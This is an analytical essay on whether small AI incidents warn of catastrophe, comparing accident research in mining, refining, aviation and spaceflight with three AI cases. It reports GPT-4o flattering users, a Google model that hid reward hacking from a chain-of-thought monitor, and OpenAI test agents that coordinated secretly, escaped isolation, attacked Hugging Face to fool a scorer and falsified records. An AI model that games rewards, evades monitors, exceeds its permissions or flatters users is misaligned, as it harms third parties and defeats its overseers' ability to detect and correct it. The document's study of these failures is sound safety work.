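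The Hugging Face attack also allowed more than one interpretation. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treated it as a warning to defenders of hospitals, utilities and financial firms. That reading is sensible and those organisations should act on it, but a hospital can repair every hole in its network without changing why the agents attacked. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained at the time that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

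*The Lemoine Effect*, another page in the supplement, argues that early alarms can make later ones harder to take seriously. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares think he was probably wrong, but they worry that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, before the technology justifies it. Others correctly dismiss the alarm, and then find it embarrassing to take the same one seriously years later, when the technology has changed.

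Embarrassment is also the main subject of Yudkowsky (2017), *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay is about signs that human-level AI is near, but its argument also applies to harmful incidents. Yudkowsky described a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three failed to react or report it. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's interpretation, the students were more afraid of looking foolish than unsure about the smoke. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for AI, only signs that someone could always explain away.

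One reader of the essay replied that people obey fire alarms largely because schools drill them to. This suggests that governments and companies could agree in advance how to respond to certain events, before anyone has a stake in explaining a particular event away. Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend preparation. They note that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. A disaster caused by a fairly stupid AI could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, if enough people in government had wanted one beforehand.

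Agreement about the lesson of an incident might not be enough to slow AI development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe harms the loser as much as the winner. A warning shot can convince both competitors that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but because the extra harm would fall on both, neither gains by dropping back. If each also believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, the warning speeds up the race. In the model, a warning slows the race only if it leads governments to change the incentives, for instance by making developers liable for the damage. Real companies have other motives too, and past cases provide evidence about whether warnings change what governments do. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, pointed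 to the failure to ban risky virus research after COVID-19, and commenters offered the Y2K computer bug and asteroid tracking as counterexamples.

Misreading is the easiest of these problems to fix, because a good investigation rules out some of the convenient explanations. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can investigate an AI as thoroughly as NASA investigated the Apollo 1 fire. They say AI companies just retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Barak disagrees, and says researchers can often trace lying and cheating to particular rewards in training, such as rewards for pleasing users or passing coding tests. That diagnosis is much less precise than NASA's, but it is enough for a developer to know what to change.

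### How far one incident should move a belief

Under Elmore's essay on warning shots, a commenter quoted the writer Gwern, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Two people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about what it means. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the disagreement should be about:

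P(danger, given the incident) = P(incident, if the danger is real) × P(danger) ÷ P(incident)

In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on course for an existential catastrophe. A certain kind of incident has a 40% chance of happening if AI is on that course and a 20% chance if it isn't. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 100 are in danger, and 40 of those have the incident. Of the 900 safe worlds, 180 have it. The incident therefore happens in 220 worlds, of which 40 are in danger, so seeing the incident should raise the person's estimate from 10% to about 18%. Chances of 4% and 2% would give the same result, because only their ratio matters.

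If the incident is equally likely in both kinds of world, the estimate stays at 10%, however frightening the incident was. A person who would raise the estimate to 18% after an incident also has to lower it, to about 8%, if the incident does not happen. Three incidents with the same two-to-one ratio would raise the estimate to 47%, but only if they were independent. Three escapes by the same company's models, trained in the same way, may provide little more evidence than one.

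The ratio for the Hugging Face attack depends on which views are being compared. Someone who thought models would never do such a thing should change their mind a good deal. The attack does much less to settle Barak's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because Barak expected visible failures of growing size, and Yudkowsky and Soares expected AIs to keep trying harder to escape. They did wrongly predict that the next attempt "won't be news".

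The rule also limits what anyone can conclude from the argument that capable systems hide. If dangerous AIs would conceal themselves, a year without incidents is about as likely with them as without them, so it is evidence of neither safety nor danger. Someone who takes incidents as proof of danger and their absence as proof of concealment is no longer using evidence. Barak suspects Yudkowsky and Soares of something like this, because he cannot see what result would change their minds. One commenter named two results that would at least shift theirs: models that almost never fail safety tests on tasks within their abilities, or a complete explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works.

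Nobody has measured the ratio for current models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose a user, and says it is unclear whether such cases foreshadow behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. In terms of Bayes' rule, this uncertainty is about how far the ratio is from one.

### Rare and enormous losses

Even if AI incidents are accurately recorded and well understood, they could still be a small part of the total danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary incidents happen a thousand times a year and cause 1 unit of harm each, while a single rare event would cause 10 million units. The expected harm from the rare event is its size multiplied by its probability. If the event had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, its expected harm would exceed that of all the ordinary incidents combined.

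| | Yearly chance of 0.1% | Yearly chance of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of ordinary incidents per year | 1,000 units | 1,000 units |
| Expected cost of the rare event per year | 10,000 units | 100 units |
| Rare event's share of the expected loss | 91% | 9% |
| Chance of ten years without the rare event | 99% | 99.99% |

At the higher probability, the rare event accounts for nearly all the expected loss, but most people would never see it. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, a government that examined ten years of records would find nothing but ten thousand small incidents, and might reasonably conclude that they were the whole problem.

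If the lower probability were correct, that government would be nearly right, and its records would look the same. Someone who first thought the two probabilities equally plausible would still give the higher one a chance of just under 50% after ten years without the event. It would take more than 2,300 such years to make the lower probability ten times as plausible as the higher one. If the event is extinction, the records arguably don't help at all, because anyone alive to read them will find that it has not happened.

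An event whose risk stays constant also comes without warning. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay gave the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start, and it is still twenty rolls just before the one comes up.

The conclusion therefore depends entirely on a probability that the records cannot supply, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates based on judgement applies again. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. Spread evenly, that is at least 1% a year, ten times the higher figure in the table. The arithmetic justifies testing what models can do and are inclined to do, to find out which figure is closer to the truth, but it cannot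 replace those tests.

Where effort should go also depends on how much it would reduce the expected loss, not only on how large that loss is. In the example, work that prevented a fifth of ordinary incidents would save 200 units a year. Work on the rare event would match that by lowering its yearly chance only from 0.1% to 0.098%, but nobody could tell from the records whether it had worked, whereas a team that prevented two hundred incidents could count them. And if the true chance was 0.001%, eliminating the rare event would save only 100 units a year. The example leaves out harms that build up slowly without any single incident, and it treats the two kinds of loss as unrelated. If small incidents and the rare event had some of the same causes, preventing small incidents would also make the rare event less likely, and the small incidents would be more informative than the table suggests.

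## What accident research in other industries found

Factories, mines and airlines have recorded small and large accidents for about a century, so their history is a way to test the resemblance claim. If attention to small accidents has prevented large ones in these industries, people who want to work from AI incidents have a precedent. The evidence is mixed, largely because "small accident" covers very different events.

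### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reported that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers still use this ratio. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he based it on work with about 1,500 organisations. His original data are not available, so nobody can check the figures.

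Safety managers drew the ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top, and inferred that the proportions are stable and that the same causes produce accidents at every level. If both were true, a factory with 600 harmless accidents and two major injuries a year could halve the harmless accidents and expect only one major injury.

But the inference could be wrong even if the ratio is exactly right. Suppose all the harmless accidents in a warehouse are dropped boxes, and the one major injury happens when a forklift hits somebody. Better gloves might prevent most of the dropped boxes, but the forklift would be just as dangerous. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) notes that European accident statistics still have roughly the triangular shape. The shape alone doesn't show whether the accidents at the top and bottom have anything in common.

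Michael Taubitz, a safety consultant quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, called Heinrich's views a "constraint" on people trying to prevent rare, severe accidents. Heinrich also blamed 88% of accidents on workers' unsafe acts, which encouraged managers to correct workers before looking at machinery.

Researchers who compared causes directly have disagreed. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) cites one study that found different causes for accidents of different severity and another, on British railways, that found similar causes. So fatal accidents often have different causes from less severe ones, but not always.

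Yorio and Moore then used records of 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine with a higher number of lesser incidents in one year was more likely to have a fatal accident in the next. The table gives the factor by which each additional incident multiplied the odds of a fatal accident.

| Additional incident in the previous year | Considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and the other incident types |
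|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lesser reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The first column fits Heinrich's triangle fairly well, but much of the effect comes from mine size, since mines with more hours worked have more accidents of every kind. In the second column, the two middle categories no longer predict deaths, while events that hurt nobody still do.

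The kinds of events involved may explain this. American mines have to report certain fires, explosions, floods and roof falls even when no one is hurt, and about three quarters of the no-injury events were falls of the roof or the rock face. Any of these falls could easily have killed someone. Yorio and Moore speculate that such events share more causes with fatal accidents than ordinary injuries do. A miner's strained back, for example, adds to the injury count, but a manager learns nothing from it about the risk of a roof fall.

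The researchers found no fixed ratio between lesser incidents and deaths, and the pattern changed with how they defined severity. They still expected that reducing lesser incidents would reduce deaths by some unknown amount. That is plausible, but they only observed the mines and did not change anything in them. Bad management may cause both more roof falls and more deaths at a mine, and reporting fewer roof falls would not improve the management.

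### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The fullest account, the federal Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), is based on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents.

That morning operators were restarting a unit after maintenance, including a 170-foot tower that separated lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. An operator had closed the valve that should have let liquid out of the tower, and for more than three hours the crew pumped flammable liquid in while none left. Their level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower. Shortly after one o'clock it showed 7.9 feet of liquid and falling, when the real depth was 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not go off.

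The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, and the pressure opened three relief valves lower down, which sent the liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum was a 1950s design, and neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, had connected it to a flare that would burn off escaping vapour. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The dead were all contractors working in or around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

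The refinery had been getting safer by the measure BP watched most closely. In July 2004 its managers showed a visiting executive a "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. Such rates mostly reflect *personal safety*, the industry's term for preventing falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker. *Process safety* means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, and it depends on other things, such as working gauges and pipe inspections. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. It added that other companies made the same mistake.

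Meanwhile the refinery's leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 a year in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked this number but did not use it to manage the refinery. Three workers died at the site in 2004, and BP still raised its managers' bonus scores. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that senior executives considered further intervention but decided against it because injury rates had improved. The federal workplace safety regulator also focused on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on sites where they were high, which left less attention for sites where a rare accident could kill many people.

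Texas City is therefore a strong counterexample to the inference from Heinrich's triangle. It is much weaker evidence against learning from incidents, because the refinery had also had small accidents of the relevant kind. Eight earlier incidents had involved the same drum and stack, and BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents. In the previous five years, operators had filled the tower beyond the gauge's range in more than three quarters of startups. Nobody reported these deviations, and managers did not look for them in the computer records. Investigating them might have led BP to the bad gauge and the missing flare before anyone died.

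General warnings had not worked either. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Consultants who surveyed the workforce found that workers had an exceptional fear of catastrophe, and that some thought managers worried too much about seat belts. Managers accepted these findings but responded mainly by trying to make workers follow rules. The warnings were correct and specific enough to act on, but the people who controlled spending did not change their priorities enough.

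The board's findings don't show that rising leaks reliably predict an explosion, because it worked backward from a refinery that had exploded and did not count refineries that had leaks and frightened workers but no explosion. Its evidence better supports the narrower claim that the injury rate can fall while the danger of an explosion grows.

The board recommended that companies measure process safety by checking whether protective work, such as inspections, is done on time and by recording near misses. But even an excellent investigation that establishes what went wrong does not ensure that the next plant is safe. BP had already received similar advice after accidents in 2000 at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland. The Baker Panel later found that BP had not established a trusting, open environment at its refinery in Toledo, Ohio, where a fire killed two workers in 2022. The U.S. Chemical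 Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) links that fire to the Texas City explosion.

### Aviation

People who favour working from incidents usually have commercial aviation in mind, and one accident shows why. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low the air traffic controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning TWA's pilots.

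In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up such a system and had NASA run it. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a confidential report. Analysts read it, sometimes call the reporter for details, remove the names and send out an alert if others could be in danger. The FAA agrees not to use the reports to punish people. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA's role is important because pilots might not report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences.

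The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents. It does not regulate airlines, so it has no rules to defend. Under international rules, the purpose of such an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators recover the flight data and cockpit voice recorders, reconstruct the flight, examine the wreckage and test possible explanations against this evidence. The board then publishes a probable cause and recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, decides which recommendations to make compulsory.

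One aviation method, which Ezell and colleagues took as a model for AI, sorts the causes of an accident into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, supervision, and the organisation. An investigator who stopped at the first level would have blamed TWA's pilots and left the confusing clearance in use.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Incident reporting can't explain the whole decline, because engines, navigation, simulators and ground-collision warnings improved in the same decades. The reports to NASA are also voluntary, so an increase may mean more mistakes or only more willingness to admit them.

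In 2016, Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this more directly, using the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after having one themselves and after accidents at other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, which supports the case for studying small failures. But they did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger.

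Even a well-designed reporting system can miss an obvious case. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused the flight-control software of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly. With help from an off-duty pilot, the crew switched off the electric controls the software was using and landed safely. Their report left out important details, and the next morning the aircraft took off with another crew and crashed, killing 189 people. Less than five months later, the same software contributed to a second crash in Ethiopia.

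### Why near misses reassure people

When something goes wrong but nobody is hurt, people tend to give too much weight to the lack of harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, proposed that managers treat these near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. In their first study, students and NASA staff and contractors rated the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed or avoided failure only by luck. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

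Dillon and Tinsley next ran experiments to test whether this changes decisions. Students operated a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could be damaged, and their payment depended on how they did. All the students received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley attributed the students' riskier choices to a drop in how dangerous the situation felt, which can happen even when people see the same statistics. They distinguished this felt risk from calculated risk in answer to a possible objection, that the students were reasoning correctly because a rover that has survived is probably somewhat sturdier than one with no history.

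Evidence from other situations supports the same conclusion. Timo Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from the 1970s suggesting that people who escaped a flood by luck became more likely to let their insurance lapse. In a Polish driving simulator, volunteers who had just had a near miss in city traffic were almost three times as likely to crash in the next dangerous situation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crash Risks May Spike Immediately After a Near Miss*. The driving result concerns the moments after a near miss, so it is weak evidence of how a company will plan next year's budget.

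The effect also depends on how people interpret the event. In later work with Matthew Cronin, which Schneier (2015) quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Dillon and Tinsley found that people took more risks when they saw near misses as disasters that did not occur, and fewer when they saw them as disasters that almost happened. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, says that near misses reassure people far more often than they warn them, and that safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely see a warning.

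Madsen also studied two decades of unmanned NASA flights, and BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that people recorded near misses more often in periods when leaders put safety above other goals. If an organisation under pressure has few near misses on record for a year, the reason may therefore be that people didn't report them.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to close the joint, and according to the design, the gas should never have damaged them.

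Hot gas had first damaged a seal in a booster joint in November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. Engineers at NASA and at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, studied the damage and concluded the joint could tolerate it. They found more damage after later flights, some of it worse, and each time found reasons to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, people mostly followed the rules, and each decision to accept some damage became a precedent for accepting a little more.

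The Challenger disaster is a harder case for the incident argument than Texas City, where BP neglected most of the warnings, because NASA and Thiokol investigated theirs. But they used the results to work out how much damage the joint could survive, when they should have asked why a seal meant to stay intact kept burning. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the disaster, objected to NASA's reasoning that an O-ring eroded through a third of its thickness had a safety factor of three. A bridge that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load has no such safety factor, because it should not have cracked at all.

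On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold would stiffen the rings and recommended waiting. NASA managers disputed their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. In the discussion, people compared only the flights with damaged rings, and saw damage at both low and high temperatures. The commission added the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had damaged rings, compared with all four flights at 63°F or colder. People who looked only at incidents could not see this fairly clear pattern.

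Past success was also a poor guide to the size of the risk. Feynman found that some working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight, but even if the engineers were right, a run that good would happen 79% of the time. The record was therefore little help in choosing between estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand, and the damaged rings should have counted for much more.

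NASA repeated the mistake. Pieces of insulating foam had struck shuttles on many flights without causing a disaster, until one broke a hole in Columbia's wing in 2003 and seven more people died.

### What carries over to AI

The most transferable lesson is to sort incidents by the harm they could have caused. A company that judges its models by how often they give offensive answers could repeat BP's mistake, because that rate might fall even as agents get better at evading their limits. For existential risk, the AI equivalents of a roof fall are events in which a model gains access it should not have, hides what it is doing or resists correction. These deserve investigation even when they do no damage, and OpenAI missed several such early signals in 2026.

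Confidential reporting should also work in AI, because it depends on how people behave and hardly at all on the technology. An engineer at an AI company who disables a monitor by mistake has the same reason to keep quiet as a pilot who descends too early. The Challenger data also show that investigators need records of uneventful runs, because without them they can't tell which conditions make a failure more likely.

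Normalisation is also a danger with AI. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that people come to rely on a system because it repeatedly works well, while severe failures may be too rare to correct their confidence. This is a framework, and they have not measured how often it happens. But a developer whose agents leave their test environment every few weeks and do no harm is in much the same position as NASA was with its O-rings.

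Other conditions that helped the older industries are weaker in AI. Rubber's response to cold doesn't change, so a relationship between temperature and damage that engineers found on 24 flights would have held on the 25th, in 1986. Engineers can be less sure that a relationship found in one AI model will survive the next round of training. A developer may also replace a model within months, while an airline may fly the same type of aircraft for thirty years. Until a model is replaced, though, its copies are more alike than any two aircraft, and engineers can rerun a failure thousands of times at little cost, which no crash investigator can do.

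Repetition helps with common failures more than with the worst ones. AI agents carry out so many tasks that even a one-in-a-million fault will turn up. Aviation also learned from its disasters, because other crews and aircraft remained to benefit from the findings. People could not learn from an existential catastrophe in this way, and a long record without one is weak evidence about the risk of such a rare and enormous loss, as the expected-loss example showed.

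The largest difference is that some AI models can recognise a test, while equipment such as a relief valve cannot. Safety inspectors have long faced a similar problem with people. At Texas City, staff ticked off startup steps that nobody had completed, and some incidents went unreported because people feared the consequences. Inspectors can respond with surprise visits and with instruments that the staff do not control. When a model can recognise tests, the evidence from good results is weakened more than the evidence from failures.

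## What investigators learned from three AI incidents

AI companies have published analyses of a chatbot that flattered its users, a mistake in a training run, and a break-in by a large group of AI agents. The flattery was the easiest to investigate, because users could see it and OpenAI could undo it within days. Google had to compare what a model wrote with what it did to find out what the training mistake had done. After the break-in, investigators had to work partly from records that the agents had falsified.

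### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that agreed with people far too readily, a tendency developers call *sycophancy*. The new version flattered users, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits the exchange to Bloomberg. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even an uncommon kind of reply could reach many of them.

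OpenAI watched the reactions over the weekend. Late Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI took longer to diagnose the problem than to withdraw the update. It first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison found that statement "relatively thin". On 2 May the company published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison (2025) compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

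In its fuller account, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to how responses were scored in training. A model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether it is safe, and each has a weight. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought this signal and the update's other changes had weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

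This could happen without any signal being faulty. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. In this invented example, the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the user-feedback signal gives them 4 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, 7.6 to 5.4. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 7 to 6.

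OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the problem. The model generally did well on the automated tests. A small number of users also tried it and seemed to like it, but people may like being flattered, so this trial had much the same weakness as the new training signal. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but none of the launch tests measured it.

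Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the good numbers over their impressions and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision. BP's managers made a similar choice at Texas City, where they trusted an improving injury rate over workers who said they were afraid.

OpenAI ended the immediate problem by restoring the old model, which it could do without knowing the cause. For later launches, it said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. Some evidence suggests its models have since improved. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports a study by the evaluation lab Transluce, which had chatbots talk to 690,853 simulated users in distress. GPT-4o reinforced users' delusions in 82% of chats, compared with about 6% for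 OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on a closely related fault, but the study can't show how much the repairs of May 2025 contributed, because the two models differ in many ways and lawsuits over users' suicides had given OpenAI another strong reason to act.

It also remains unclear how much each training change contributed to the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Ablation tests of the kind METR recommends could separate the causes, but OpenAI's published account includes none.

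### Google's training error

Google's mistake harmed nobody, but it is more worrying for people who rely on reading a model's reasoning. On 13 October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) announced the company's safety work on a new model. Google had disclosed that, in an earlier training run, it accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's chain of thought. The model could therefore lose points for writing about a shortcut as well as for taking one.

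The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model.

| What Google measured | Change over the course of training |
|---|---|
| How often words about hacking appeared | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
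| Share of reward hacks that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

This fits the research that Ezell and colleagues cited, in which models hid reward hacking after developers penalised them for reasoning about it. The models' wording appeared to improve while their solutions got worse.

A monitor that read only the model's reasoning would have missed roughly four times as many shortcuts at the end as at the start. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the 26% rise in suspicious features means 26% more shortcuts, it took 126 at the end and didn't mention about 46. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, or about 10%, while the telltale wording fell 61%, so the model was probably also using fewer telltale words about the shortcuts it still mentioned. These figures are approximate because the features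 are only signs of reward hacking.

A model does not need a plan to deceive anyone for this to happen. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses training in which an agent earns a reward for finishing a task and loses points when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Breaking the rule pays when

(chance that the shortcut works × reward) − (chance of being caught × penalty) > (chance that honest work succeeds × reward)

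Suppose a model gains one point when its work succeeds and loses one point when a monitor catches it taking a shortcut. Shortcuts succeed 90% of the time and honest work 40% of the time, so honest work averages 0.4 points. A shortcut averages 0.1 points if the monitor catches 80% of them and 0.6 if it catches 30%. Shortcuts score higher than honest work whenever the monitor catches fewer than half of them. The model can therefore raise its score by taking fewer shortcuts or by becoming harder to catch. If the monitor reads the model's reasoning, leaving shortcuts out of that reasoning may be the easier change to learn.

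Google had better evidence for its diagnosis than OpenAI had in the GPT-4o case, because it could compare the run with a similar one. In that run, the part of training that imposed the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning was why the model stopped mentioning hacking. It doesn't by itself show that the pressure caused the increase in shortcuts, because models often learn more shortcuts as training continues.

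The fix was to keep the penalty from affecting the reasoning, and Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes there. Engineers who read an alarming plan in a model's reasoning therefore have to find another way to change the behaviour. They accept this restriction because the reasoning is useful evidence only while the model is not rewarded for censoring it.

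One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model, or how often companies make the same mistake without noticing. Cheng adds a related concern about Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model that is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability did not yet exist. The ability makes it less reassuring when the model's chain of thought shows nothing worrying, though it isn't evidence that the model hides anything.

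In the mining study's terms, Google's error is more like a roof fall than a strained back. It did no damage, but it weakened a protection that people would need against a much more dangerous model.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data, called a *flag*, as proof. OpenAI ran the test to find out what its models could do, so it switched off some of the safeguards its customers' models have. It also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

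The trouble had begun two months earlier, in training. OpenAI gives most of these dates in its account of the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed this and some of the messages |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
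| 8 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut the agents off, and agents turned to OpenAI's own research systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it made the connection with Hugging Face |
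| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings |

OpenAI nearly discovered the problem in early July. When it rebuilt the system after the outage, it erased the agents' messages without realising they were important. The people leading the response did not know that agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in late May. Testing resumed, and both isolation and monitoring failed again.

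Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Most of the attackers were copies of OpenAI's internal research model, but about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

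The investigation found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about the test's automatic scorer so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said the agents wanted to steal the answers, and Platformer acknowledged that it had been repeating this mistake since July. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had, and the attack gained them nothing.

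The correction matters because a company that believed the first explanation might try to fix the problem by hiding its answers more carefully, which would not have stopped agents that already had them.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own task but would give the others information about the scorer. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. According to Platformer, the investigators' search found only three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

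### OpenAI's diagnosis and repairs

OpenAI attributed the agents' conduct to four patterns of behaviour:

- Reward hacking: agents tried to cheat on the test. In one training run that helped to produce the main model, this kind of cheating became more common, and training rewarded it.
- Persistence on tasks that seemed impossible: agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.
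- Unauthorised communication: OpenAI believes that agents learned to cooperate in training exercises that allowed it, and then did so where it was forbidden.
- Adopting goals from one another: one agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

The evidence is clearest for persistence. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which made each one about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Part of this difference may be because agents that finished their tasks quickly had less time to find the board.

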